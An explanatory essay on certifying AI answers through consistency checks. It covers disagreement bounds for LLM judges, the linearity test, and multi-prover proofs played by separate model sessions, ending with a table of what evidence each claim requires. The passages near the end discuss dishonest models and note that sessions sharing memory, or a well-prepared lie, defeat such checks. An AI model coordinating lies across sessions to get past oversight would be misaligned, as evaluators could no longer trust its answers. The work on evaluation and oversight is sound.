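An organisation that cannot check a model's answers may ask a second model to judge them, and a third to judge the second. Suppose two judges answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 30. On each of those 30, exactly one judge is right, so together they give at most 30 + 2 × 70 = 170 correct answers, and they cannot both be more than 85% accurate. If the organisation requires 90% from each, it can tell that at least one judge falls short without knowing any of the correct answers.

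*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) develops this kind of reasoning, which uses a group's observed pattern of responses to rule out conflicting evaluations of that group. The reasoning works for factual questions with a fixed list of possible answers. If two judges disagree on only five of 100 questions, they could both be 97% accurate, or both be wrong about the other 95. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) compares alarms based on this reasoning to error-correcting codes that can detect only some errors.

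In a good error-correcting code, any two valid messages differ in many places, so a few errors cannot turn one valid message into another. Coherent opinions lack this property, but where correct answers have it, consistency can certify them.

### Three questions that certify a function

In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a test for programs that are supposed to compute a linear function. In the simplest case, an input is a string of n zeros and ones, and a linear function picks out certain positions and reports whether they contain an odd number of ones. Write x ⊕ y for the string that has a one wherever x and y differ. A function f is linear exactly when

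f(x) ⊕ f(y) = f(x ⊕ y) for all x and y.

The tester draws x and y at random, asks for the three values separately, and checks the equation. Like transitivity, this is a requirement on three answers. But a pass rate close to 100% proves that f agrees with some linear function on nearly all inputs, which no number of circle-free triads can prove. If f passes with probability 1 − ε, the two agree on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

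The proof is short. For each linear function L, let c(L) be the share of inputs on which f agrees with L minus the share on which it disagrees. Two standard facts from Fourier analysis are that the squares of all the c(L) add up to 1, and that the pass probability is

½ + ½ × (sum of all c(L)³).

The squares sum to 1, so the sum of the cubes is at most the largest c(L). The pass probability is therefore at most ½ + ½ × (largest c(L)). This bound equals the share of inputs on which f agrees with the nearest linear function.

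The guarantee does not depend on the length of the input. If 299 random sets of three all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the program matches some linear function on more than 99% of inputs, even if there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

The tester must still find out whether the program is close to the right linear function. Any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the program is close to a wrong one, it gives the right answer on at most 51% of inputs, and its answers on ten random inputs would all match independently verified ones with a probability of at most 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%. So 897 unverified answers and ten verified ones are enough to certify the program. The tester can also correct the remaining errors. To find the value at x, it picks a random r and computes f(r) ⊕ f(x ⊕ r). Each of these two inputs is random on its own, so the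 result is right at least 98% of the time.

Swapping two adjacent patients in a ranking of 30 gives another ranking without circles that differs from the first in only one of 435 comparisons. Ten verified comparisons would almost certainly miss the difference. Rankings without circles, coherent opinions and coherent probabilities can all be changed slightly and remain just as consistent, so a few verified answers are not enough to identify the right version.

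The linearity test needs a proof that the correct function is linear, a way to draw inputs uniformly at random, and answers that do not depend on the other questions in the set. Using fresh sessions meets the last condition. Open-ended questions do not meet the first two as they stand, but they can be converted into a form that does. For any list of claims, a tester can pick a random subset and ask whether an odd number of the claims in it are true. The correct answer is a linear function of the subset, and a model that passes the test gives answers close to those implied by some fixed assignment of truth values to the claims. But the certificate also depends on having answers that are easy to verify, and verifying even one of these requires knowing the truth of about half the claims on the list.

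### Questioning separated answerers

In a multi-prover interactive proof, which Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced in 1988, a verifier compares the answers of two provers who cannot communicate. Suppose the provers claim that a school timetable can meet 1,000 rules, each involving three yes-or-no decisions. In each round, the verifier picks a rule at random and asks one prover for its three decisions. It then asks the other prover for one of those three, also picked at random. The provers pass if the three decisions obey the rule and both provers give the same answer for the shared decision.

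If the timetable exists, both provers can answer from it and always pass. Suppose instead that every possible timetable breaks at least 10% of the rules. The answers of the prover who gives single decisions form a timetable, so at least 10% of the time the verifier picks a rule that this timetable breaks. To satisfy that rule, the other prover must change at least one of the three decisions, and there is at least a one-in-three chance that the verifier asked the single-decision prover about a changed one. Each round therefore catches the provers with probability at least 3.3%, and they pass 100 rounds with probability at most 3.4%. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1991 that methods of this type can confirm claims whose written proofs would be far too long for the verifier to read.

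Two fresh sessions of one language model can play the provers. They share the same weights and therefore the same strategy, but the guarantee already allows the provers to agree on any strategy beforehand. The guarantee fails if one session can see the other's question or answer, for example through shared memory or files. It also needs false claims to break a much larger share of the rules than true ones. If the best timetable broke one rule out of 1,000, perhaps only one round in 3,000 would catch the provers. For formal claims, mathematicians can rewrite the rules so that every false claim breaks many of them.

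Open-ended questions have no such rules. "Is this treatment safe for pregnant women?" does not break down into conditions that a verifier can check and that only a true answer could meet. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could expose dishonest models, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That may hold when the model has to improvise a lie in each session. But two sessions that share a mistaken belief or a well-prepared lie will give matching accounts. The provers with the impossible timetable fail because no consistent story would support their claim, whereas a consistent story can usually be told to support a false answer to an open question.

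### What each claim needs

The table sets out what a tester needs for the claims that people most often want to make.

| Claim | Checks needed | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of these answers is wrong | One violation | Certainty that the requirement holds among correct answers |
| The contradiction is stable | The same violation among majority answers, each well above a bare majority | None |
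| These probabilities are coherent | A linear program over all the events, with zero profit | None, but the claim covers only those events |
| Violations occur in under 1% of cases | 299 independent sets without a violation | Questions drawn from the intended use |
| Violations are rare even in the worst case | Adversarial search, repeated with different methods | No search can prove this, so it remains a judgement |
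| At least one of two judges is less than 90% accurate | Disagreement on more than 20% of yes-or-no questions | Certainty that each question has one correct answer |
| The ranking is right | No circles, and stable rankings | Comparisons that experts have checked, including close ones |
| The forecasts are accurate | Coherence, as an early warning only | Outcomes of similar questions |
| The program is right on 99% of inputs | 299 passes of the linearity test | Proof that the correct function is linear, and about ten verified answers |
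| A solution to a formal problem exists | Many rounds with separated provers | Rules that every false claim breaks often, and proof of separation |
| The answer to an open-ended question is right | None is sufficient | Experiments, outcomes or experts who can judge the answer itself |
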